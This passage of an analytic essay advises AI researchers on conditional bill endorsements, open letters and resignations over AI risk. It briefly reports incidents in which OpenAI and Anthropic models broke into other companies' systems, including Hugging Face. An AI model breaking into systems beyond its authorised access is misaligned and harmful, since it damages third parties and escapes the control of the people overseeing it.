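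It is harder to say whose objection worked. Public Citizen and Carson gave the sponsors a reason to change the clause, and people like Bullock told them which change would be enough. Sponsors have little reason to make a costly concession if they hear only friendly suggestions, but they may conclude that no concession will help if they hear only condemnation.

The news may better explain some of the other improvements. The sponsors introduced the bill in the same week that details emerged of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The faster reporting deadline and the power to suspend a model both address the kind of worry such an incident raises, though the sponsors had probably drafted much of the bill by then.

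The September letter has no comparable result. The senators had published no text before the letter, so outsiders can't tell whether they changed anything in response. The talks stalled within two weeks. The letter's signatories can still use it to judge the 2027 bills, if they are willing to oppose one that falls short.

The Accord gave opponents of a law something to cite. At the White House on September 29, House Speaker Mike Johnson declined to commit to legislation and praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. We would expect to see this if the Accord were crowding out legislation. But the Senate talks had stalled before the White House released the document, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that Trump opposed regulation. Johnson might well have declined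 to act even without the Accord.

Supporters of a law did not treat the Accord as the end of the matter. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that a week later Democrats were still demanding answers about a separate White House AI framework that the administration had kept secret. Warner promised to keep pushing his bill. Two weeks before the signing, the coalition had written that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", so nobody could plausibly claim afterwards that the Accord had met its demands. If the Accord eased the pressure for a law, it probably did so among legislators who had not yet taken a side, but no one has measured that.

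### A model statement

A researcher who wanted a stronger FRONTIER Act could send its sponsors these 74 words, and publish them at the same time.

> I will support the FRONTIER Act if its sponsors amend it to protect employees who report dangers and to let states pass stricter audit rules. Without both changes, I oppose it. Even the amended bill would let companies release models without first proving them safe, so Congress should require that proof by 2028. I will publish my judgement of the final text before the committee votes. I own no AI shares and take no money from AI companies.

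- **"If its sponsors protect employees …"** The conditions come first, so a quotation that begins at "I will support" starts in the middle of a sentence. Both conditions name something that a reader can look for in the bill.
- **"Without both changes, I oppose it."** The sponsors can't make one change and claim her support. She should write this only if she would honestly prefer no bill to the July text. Otherwise "I do not support it" is accurate, though it gives her less to bargain with.
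- **"Even the amended bill …"** She says what will still be missing before anyone can call the amended bill adequate, and gives a date by which the next step should follow.
- **"I will publish my judgement …"** The sponsors may meet both conditions and remove something else, as happened between June and July. A promise to read the final text lets her respond to that, and gives reporters a reason to ask her about it.
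- **"I own no AI shares …"** An employee of an AI company would have to replace this sentence with her employer's name and a mention of her shares.

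## Signing an open letter, or refusing to

With an open letter, a researcher can seldom put her conditions first, as she could in her own statement, because someone else has fixed the text. She can only sign or refuse, and if she signs, she endorses every sentence, including those she would have worded differently.

### Why long lists go with weak demands

The organisers of an open letter want a strong demand and many signatures, but a stronger demand gets fewer signatures. Suppose 80% of researchers accept each of three demands, independently of their views on the other two. Only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) then accept all three. People who accept one demand are usually more likely to accept the others, so the real loss is smaller. But a letter with three demands, like the one that twenty groups sent the Senate in September 2026, still loses people who would have signed a letter making only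 one of them. Vague wording wins some of them back, but then nobody can check whether the demands have been met.

| Letter | What signatories asked for | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments, March 2023 | At least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium if companies refused | Over 30,000 people in the end, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | No leading company announced a pause |
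| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | That the world treat extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The president of the European Commission quoted it to the European Parliament |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and, later, many thousands of others | The United States has not adopted a ban |
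| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development | 1,134 employees of AI companies on the first day | Heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September |

The heads of the three companies signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, which required nothing of them, but did not sign the pause letter or the call for a ban. Their signatures were still newsworthy, because few industries warn that their own product might kill everyone. The statement was also short enough for a politician to read aloud in full.

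Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, dismissed the October 2025 statement as too vague to turn into policy. Nine months later, when he was at OpenAI, he signed Pacing the Frontier. Its demand is much milder than a ban, but it at least names a government and an action for that government to take.

### What a missing name tells readers

Suppose 200 experts see a letter and half of them agree with it. If 60 of those 100 sign and nobody else does, 140 names are missing, 40 of which belong to people who agree. A reader who sees that a particular expert hasn't signed should lower the estimated chance that the expert agrees from 50% to about 29%. If 95 of the 100 had signed, the estimate would fall to about 5%. A missing name is therefore the strongest evidence of disagreement when nearly everyone who agrees has signed, which is more likely in a small group that everybody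 is watching.

In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Google and OpenAI signed. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Dario Amodei then published a blog post to correct what readers had inferred from the missing signature. He insisted that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models and described the less capable ones as a public good.

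If a junior researcher's name is missing from a list of thousands, few people would draw any conclusion. She may not have heard of the letter, or her employer may forbid signing. If journalists are likely to notice her absence, she should have a short explanation ready.

### Two opposite reasons to refuse the pause letter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about advanced AI for about two decades, did not sign the pause letter. In *TIME* a week after it appeared, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed. But he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to solve it.

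The letter dealt largely with systems that compete with humans at ordinary tasks. Yudkowsky was concerned about AI smarter than humans, which he expected to kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like current methods. He thought that learning to make such a system safe could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause would hardly help. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

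In the terms of the earlier calculation, Yudkowsky thought *D* was positive and still refused. He did not object to the pause itself, but signing would have put his name to an account of the problem that he considered far too mild. Two months later, he and his colleague Nate Soares did sign the one-sentence statement, which proposed no remedy and so could not propose an inadequate one. They wrote afterwards that it severely understated the danger.

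His refusal probably drew more attention to his position than signing would have. Within days, a reporter asked about the essay at a White House briefing. His refusal got this attention because he was already well known and the letter was widely discussed. A less prominent person who refused would have had trouble getting her reasons published.

Other critics refused to sign because they thought the letter exaggerated. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied that the letter focused on hypothetical powerful minds and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They agreed with some of its proposals, including ways to mark AI-generated material, but wanted regulation of present systems.

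Part of their complaint was that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. That weakens the claim about distraction, at least for ordinary readers, but doesn't settle whether legislators with little time will deal with one problem at the expense of the other.

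### Pacing the Frontier

The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier were worried that AI systems which automate AI research might improve faster than anyone could understand or control. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support work on the "technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. An engineer could therefore sign whether they wanted to slow down at once or only wanted the option, and wanted it never to be used.

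In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the public list from the day of publication. Anthropic's employees supplied 533 of the 1,134 signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously, as some signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter had. Anonymous signatures raise the total but don't put anyone's reputation behind the demand. Some of these people may simply dislike publicity, but others presumably thought it was risky to sign publicly even though a chief executive had.

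Seventy signatories added a public comment, a useful remedy for the fixed text because they could support the request and also say that it was not enough. Some went well beyond the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival required coordinating to slow the race.

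Public refusals to sign because the letter was too weak are hard to find. Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign, so the people most likely to think it weak, such as campaigners for a ban, were not eligible. An employee who agreed with them could have argued that governments would fund research into slowing down and treat it as a substitute for slowing down. But a government that wants to enforce a slowdown will need some way to verify it, and such research could plausibly lead to one.

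Not all the signatories stayed satisfied. Jacob Coxon signed in July and announced on September 9 that he had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, which grew further when company heads called for a slowdown. The letter may have made those calls easier, since many colleagues had already signed something similar. But the executives may also have been responding to incidents that summer in which their models broke into other companies' systems.

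### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long. The statement says that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that such systems might slip out of human control and leave too much power in too few hands. It accuses Anthropic of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject the company's reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good. An introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but says the statement singles out Anthropic because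 only it presents itself as an AI safety company.

The coalition was very mixed. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) lists safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Soares signed, as did the heads of several PauseAI groups and of Control AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Other signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal, and Oliver Hart, one of the economists who modelled exit and voice among shareholders. About 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and the organisers counted more than 1,000 five days later.

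People who disagree so deeply could sign the same statement because, though harsh, it proposes no policy. A campaigner for a pause can take "reject" to mean that governments should stop Anthropic, while an accelerationist can take it to mean that they should ignore its requests for regulation. People with different concerns can also agree with the charge about branding. Heidy Khlaaf, whose criticism appears in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, thinks that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present errors and misuse. She could object to what she called a "veneer of safety" without sharing Soares's fears.

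The timing was better for publicity than for investors. Companies usually price a new share issue the evening before trading begins, so most large buyers would have had to decide within hours.

#### How well the charges hold up

The evidence for the first charge is good. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic's own share filing, in which the company says that Claude writes over 90% of its code and that the company may "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Amodei had written in September that self-improving AI must be pursued very carefully, if at all. Anthropic can argue that it is pursuing self-improvement carefully, but not that it is staying out of the race.

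The second charge is partly right. Anthropic did remove its promise to pause, but not "quietly", since it announced the new policy and gave its reasons. On lobbying, critics can point to Anthropic's request that California remove enforcement powers from SB 1047, and to its own draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would override so much state law. The bill's merit is therefore doubtful, but whether it was "self-serving" depends on Anthropic's motives, and Anthropic had also endorsed California's SB 53, which bound Anthropic itself.

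The conclusion is ambiguous. Many Anthropic employees could agree with it in an absolute sense, since few people who fear advanced AI would call any frontier company safe. But readers are more likely to take it as a comparison with other companies, and the Future of Life Institute's own panel had graded Anthropic above its competitors in July. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, now called Anthropic the most guilty of all on self-improvement. Both assessments can be true, because a company can have better safeguards than its competitors and still do more to speed up the race.

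#### The company's defence and the doubts of others

Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, after Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy was a weak example because it no longer contained the promise its critics cared about most. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's share filing warned investors about a different danger, a political backlash against its stance on safety.

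Some people in AI safety have a mixed view of Anthropic, which the statement's three hostile sentences don't capture well. Three weeks before the statement, Mowshowitz wrote that a company can be the best available alternative and still fall short of what is needed. He credited Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong, though inadequate, safety culture, but found some of its other conduct deeply disappointing. Someone who agrees with him would have to leave out the favorable part of her opinion to sign.

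In *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Center for AI Safety had itself described part of the problem as a trap for the whole industry, in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. If so, turning investors away from Anthropic might only move money to a competitor that makes fewer promises. The statement's supporters can reply that a reassuring brand also causes harm.

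The campaign may also make insiders more cautious. The Future of Life Institute's evidence against Anthropic included Evan Hubinger's warning that AI might kill everyone within a decade. Hubinger had volunteered the warning while working at Anthropic, and companies that see such remarks used against them have a reason to discourage similar ones.

#### Hendrycks's claim about the missing names

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, claimed that some groups privately agreed with the statement but did not sign because they feared for their relationships or funding. He did not name the groups, so nobody can check how many there were or what they told him.

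The claim is plausible, since AI safety is a small field and some of its nonprofits hope to get money from people close to Anthropic. But an organiser would prefer to explain missing names by fear rather than disagreement, and people often soften a refusal by saying they agree in principle. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are not among the roughly 90 names on the statement's website. Outsiders can't tell whether they were afraid, disagreed, were busy or were never invited.

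A group that keeps quiet to protect its funding should at least tell its own board. If it is keeping quiet about one company for this reason, readers of its reports on that company would want to know.

### What letters change

Few studies measure how open letters affect press coverage, public opinion or law. Researchers would need to know what would have happened without the letter, which is hard to tell because organisers usually publish when the subject is already in the news.

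Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signatories of the 2023 pause letter why they had signed. Many wanted to raise an alarm about the speed of competition, and few expected companies to stop. So the letter did not simply fail by their own standard when no company paused, but its text was a poor guide to what they believed.

The closest experiments on opinion tested messages about scientific agreement, which a long list of experts is also meant to show. In 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues reported testing such messages about climate change on more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. Learning that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change corrected many people's underestimates of that agreement and slightly increased their belief and worry. It did not directly increase their support for public action. An AI letter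 probably has even less effect, because readers can easily find experts who disagree with it.

The evidence that open letters change law is only suggestive. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they shared the pause letter's core message, though they found parts of it too alarmist. They promised rules for powerful general-purpose models, and the Parliament adopted a version with such rules in June. But the success of ChatGPT had been pushing them toward such rules for months. A researcher deciding whether to sign should assume that the letter will have a small effect on policy, and that her own signature will account for only a small part of that effect. Signing may well have a larger effect on how people see her.

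### Before signing

She should ask who drafted the text. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of Pacing the Frontier, so its employees were signing something their employer could accept. It is less clear who organised the MisAnthropic Statement. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says that the centre "joined" a coalition, but Constantin reports that the centre organised the statement, and the contact addresses on the website are the centre's. This matters to a signatory because the organiser writes the press release and answers journalists' questions. She can ask to see the press release before she signs.

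Who gains from a letter also matters. Musk signed the 2023 call for a pause the same month he incorporated xAI, which would have to catch up with the companies he was asking to stop. Igor Babuschkin, who signed the MisAnthropic Statement, co-founded xAI, and Hendrycks has advised it for a token salary. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's. These interests don't make the charges false, but they are a reason to check the charges against the filing, the old safety policy and the text of the bills rather than rely on the number of signatures.

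Finally, she should work out which sentence people will quote, because it may not be one she signed. The headline of Combs (2026), *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, echoes a separate remark by Tegmark, and the statement doesn't mention loved ones. Pinker was one of those petitioners, though he had argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that fears of AI destroying humanity were misplaced. The Future of Life Institute's press release said the statement called to "curb Anthropic's political influence", but that call is not in the published text. Writing alone wouldn't protect her either, since much of the reaction to Yudkowsky's essay was about airstrikes.

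A researcher deciding whether to sign can pick out the letter's shortest and harshest sentence and imagine defending it on the radio without the rest of the letter. If she could defend the claim "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" but not the word "quietly", she can ask the organisers to remove that word. If they refuse, she can publish the part she believes under her own name.

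## Resigning from an AI company

Resigning, unlike signing a letter, is something an employee can do only once at each company, so she has good reason to work out beforehand what leaving would change.

### What a resignation does and what it gives up

Resigning ends the researcher's own part in the work. For someone like George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, that may be reason enough to resign, even without an announcement. Any wider effect depends on other people learning why the researcher left.

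A researcher's warning can be more believable if she gives up money to deliver it. Suppose half of the employees who call AI dangerous mean it, and the other half mainly want attention. If 40% of the sincere ones would give up half a million dollars in shares to deliver the warning, but only 5% of the others would, then someone who does so has about an 89% chance of being sincere. Listeners still don't know whether she is right, because people also give up money for mistaken beliefs. And they learn less about her sincerity if her shares vested years ago or a competitor has already offered her a job.

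A former employee can also tell outsiders what she saw, as far as her confidentiality agreement allows. Her departure may prompt colleagues to say publicly what they had said only in private.

A researcher who resigns loses her inside access. Her knowledge of unreleased models will be out of date within months, she has no say in who replaces her, and the company doesn't have to consult her when it sets its next safety standard. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he was co-leading Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI smarter than humans. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. According to Lawfare, the company dissolved the team almost as soon as Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had left. Leike said the team had already been struggling to get computing power, so he might not have saved much by staying.

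Other safety researchers left OpenAI over the following months. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, had left by August 2024. This pattern fits Hirschman's account of exit, which predicts that the people most likely to object to the next shortcut will leave first.

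### Six departures

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that the best-known resignations over AI risk carried similar warnings but had very different audiences. The resignations also differed in what each person lost and asked for.

| Who left | Stated reason | Cost | Demand | Reach | Traceable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, senior researcher at Google, May 2023 | To speak freely about AI's dangers | Probably modest, since he was 75 and near retirement | Nothing specific at first | Worldwide press coverage | No change in law or company rules |
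| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher at OpenAI, April 2024 | He no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it neared AGI | Risked shares worth about $1.7 million, but kept them | That companies let staff criticise and warn | Press coverage, mainly from May | OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms |
| Jan Leike, head of alignment at OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Unknown; he joined Anthropic the same month | That OpenAI put safety first | 6.1 million views | OpenAI dissolved his team |
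| Mrinank Sharma, safeguards researcher at Anthropic, February 2026 | Constant pressure to set aside what matters most | Not public | None | About 1 million views | None |
| Jacob Coxon, researcher at Anthropic, September 2026 | Companies were racing to build self-improving AI | All his Anthropic shares, which had not vested | Possibly a temporary ban on more capable models | Over 100 million views | Colleagues confirmed much of his account |
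| David Robinson, safety staff at OpenAI, October 2026 | Launches came too fast for the care he thought necessary | Not public | Safeguards like those of nuclear plants | Magazine essay with no public count | None |

The last column can leave out real effects. Hinton, one of the field's most famous scientists, was free to speak after he left Google, and he has since signed letters, advised politicians and persuaded some colleagues to take the danger seriously. No one knows which of these things would have happened if he had stayed.

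Sharma's letter shows how little a warning can achieve when it includes no specific request. He wrote of "interconnected crises" well beyond AI and said he planned to become invisible and study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and there is no sign that his letter affected the decision. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same week as Sharma, at least objected to a decision the company could reverse, which was to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

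Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and said he had led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that a company working by trial and error is bound to fail from time to time, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. Matias (2026), a researcher, called Robinson one of the most pragmatic people he knew and thought his departure worth noticing for that reason. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that the company had also cancelled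 a model launch that week after the model failed safety tests. OpenAI made that decision before Robinson's essay appeared, so the essay can hardly have caused it.

### The rule that OpenAI withdrew

Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an exit agreement. The agreement, which Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to mention that it existed.

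Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. This left him free to say that he had given up the money to keep his right to speak, and his statement gave reporters a lead.

The day after Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should never have existed and that he was embarrassed by it. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the ban on criticism, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. It also removed the ban from its standard departure papers, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

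Few departures have so clearly changed a company's rules. Kokotajlo's refusal exposed a fact that outsiders could check, and Piper obtained the documents. The remedy was obvious, and OpenAI could carry it out with an email, without losing ground to competitors. Employees who had no quarrel with the company's safety work also wanted the clause gone, because it threatened their own shares. Someone who resigns over the speed of AI development has none of these advantages.

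On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The letter asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to allow open criticism as long as it protects trade secrets. It also asked them not to punish staff who made confidential information public after other channels had failed.

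The letter came after OpenAI had changed its terms, so it can't have caused that change. Its purpose was to extend the principle to other companies and to cases that OpenAI's concession did not cover. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses. It said it had stopped using them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

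The letter's legal argument may have had the most lasting influence. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but a company can do something very dangerous with AI without breaking any law. California later protected people who report some of these dangers in SB 53. The letter deserves only part of the credit, because SB 1047 already had whistleblower clauses when the letter appeared.

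### Jacob Coxon's posts

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On the evening of September 8, 2026, California time, he posted seven messages on X. He wrote that he had spent three years doing this work at OpenAI and Anthropic and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to get there responsibly.

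He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He therefore had no reason to talk up Anthropic's value, and he would lose money if his accusation hurt OpenAI.

Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected the pressure of the race to make it cut corners later. His posts therefore contained a forecast and a report of what colleagues had said in private, but no evidence of a particular violation. Outsiders could not check the private remarks, and critics questioned his experience instead. In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was "surprised" that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer's figure was lower than Coxon's own and left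 out his time at OpenAI, but the phrase "three years at both" did make it easy to overlook how short his time at Anthropic had been.

People who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger wrote the same evening that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, posted in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Their colleague Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate". Their support made it harder to dismiss the account as the complaint of a new employee who hadn't understood the company.

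Hubinger and Marks revealed at least as much as Coxon did without resigning, though they might have kept quiet if he hadn't resigned first.

Anthropic formally replied with the same statement about strong safeguards that it gave other reporters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further. On September 12 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) compared the two men's texts and found that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

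Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that a company winning the race and preparing to sell shares should not set the race's pace. He granted that Amodei's concern was genuine. A chief executive who sincerely agrees with a critic can still gain by it, because reporters then have no dispute to write about and the company still makes the decision.

### Why so many people saw them

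Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views within about a day and 169 million by September 13, about 28 times as many as Leike's. X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can account for several, and the view counts don't establish the claim in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) that the posts reached over 100 million people. Coxon's post still had far more views than any earlier resignation, although Coxon was less senior than Hinton or Leike.

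Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to existing public anger about data centres. Independent polls found that opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents in one survey opposed building them rapidly, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. When Leike left in 2024, hardly anyone was tracking the subject. But people who fear higher electricity bills don't necessarily fear extinction, so the backlash better explains why the public was ready to think badly of AI companies than why people were interested in Coxon's particular claim.

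That summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fit his claim more closely. Leike had no such event to point to, but readers in 2026 could connect a warning about losing control of AI with news they had already seen.

Neither explanation accounts for why this happened in that particular week, or why the attention went to Coxon instead of someone better known. He also had early help from the *Wall Street Journal*, which published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and from several accounts that follow AI policy, which shared it within 15 minutes. Hubinger's reply came before most of the views, so it may have caused some of them, though a post that is already spreading also attracts replies.

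A small early lead can grow very large through what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in 1999 as an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and when they repeat it, it seems more plausible to others. Some also repeat it to fit in. This can happen whether the claim is true or false, so 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more accurate than Sharma.

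His colleagues' replies need a different explanation. Marks and Hubinger already feared AI before they read X that evening, and they said so openly once somebody else had. Some commentators call this a preference cascade. An outsider should therefore learn a good deal from an Anthropic researcher's reply, but almost nothing from the millionth repost.

A single case can't show how much each cause contributed. I think public mood was not enough by itself, since Robinson's essay appeared less than four weeks later and seems to have attracted far less attention. But that could also be because he published in a magazine and the warning was no longer new.

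### What changed afterwards

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development when the posts appeared. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

Three weeks later, Cruz blocked Mark Warner's attempt to pass a stronger bill than the bipartisan one on which Senate talks had stalled. Cruz may well have been frightened and still have thought Warner's bill was a bad answer. Nobody has traced a law in any country to Coxon's resignation.

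It is harder to tell whether the resignation changed company practice. In September Anthropic promised independent evaluators access like that of an employee, and Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would do the same. The announcement came only four days after Coxon's posts, and Amodei's essay opened with two of the same concerns. But Amodei's plan was so detailed that he had probably been working on it for longer than four days, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the question for weeks. The resignation may have hastened the announcement or made it harder to weaken, but the July letter and the break-ins could have led to it anyway.

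Cascades sometimes produce law. Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. National alarm about it from 1978 helped bring about the Superfund law of 1980, which made polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, although Kuran and Sunstein considered the evidence of harm to residents weak. Campaigners there had more than two years and a demand that any legislator could understand. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon never said what anyone should do. That was slightly unfair, because Coxon had mentioned a ban, but only tentatively and in the sixth of his seven posts. Judging by the copy in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the third post had about 24 million views when the first had passed 100 million, so most people who saw his warning probably never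 reached the mention of a ban.

### Legal protection in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives AI employees the most specific protection in the United States. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

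The law has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might leave out a pretraining researcher like Coxon, and it doesn't protect someone who goes to the press or posts on X. California's general law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or other violation to officials, but Coxon did not allege one.

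New York's labour law covers more people, including former employees and many contractors. It protects someone who tells a supervisor or public body about an activity she reasonably believes is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In most cases she must first try in good faith to alert the employer.

European Union whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. They can protect someone who goes public if official reports brought no proper response in time or the danger to the public is imminent. American federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, which could include false statements about safety in a securities filing. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect whistleblowers at AI companies in every state, but Congress has not passed it.

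### How to leave usefully

An employee who is thinking of resigning over safety can do most of the useful work before she hands in her notice.

1. Raise the matter inside the company, in writing, with someone who has the power to fix it, and ask for an answer by a certain date. If the company agrees, she may not need to leave. If it refuses, she can later say exactly what it refused. People often complain for months in conversation and then have nothing to show for it.
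2. See an employment lawyer before signing or sending anything. The lawyer can say which laws cover her, whom she may tell and what happens to her shares. Kokotajlo kept his freedom to speak by not signing, and most people who signed the same papers had to wait for OpenAI to release them.
3. Keep lawful records. She can write down whom she warned, when, and what they answered, without copying confidential files. If a document matters, her lawyer can advise on showing it to a regulator. Federal law gives some protection for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. Sending files to a private email account gives the company a reason to dismiss her that has nothing to do with her warning. Bot Mutiny notes reports that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information shortly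 before Robinson resigned.
4. Ask for one thing that a named person or body can do, and put it in the first paragraph. "AI companies should be more careful" gives nobody a task. "OpenAI's board should keep research models off the internet until outside testers have failed to break the containment" does, and reporters can ask the board about it a month later.
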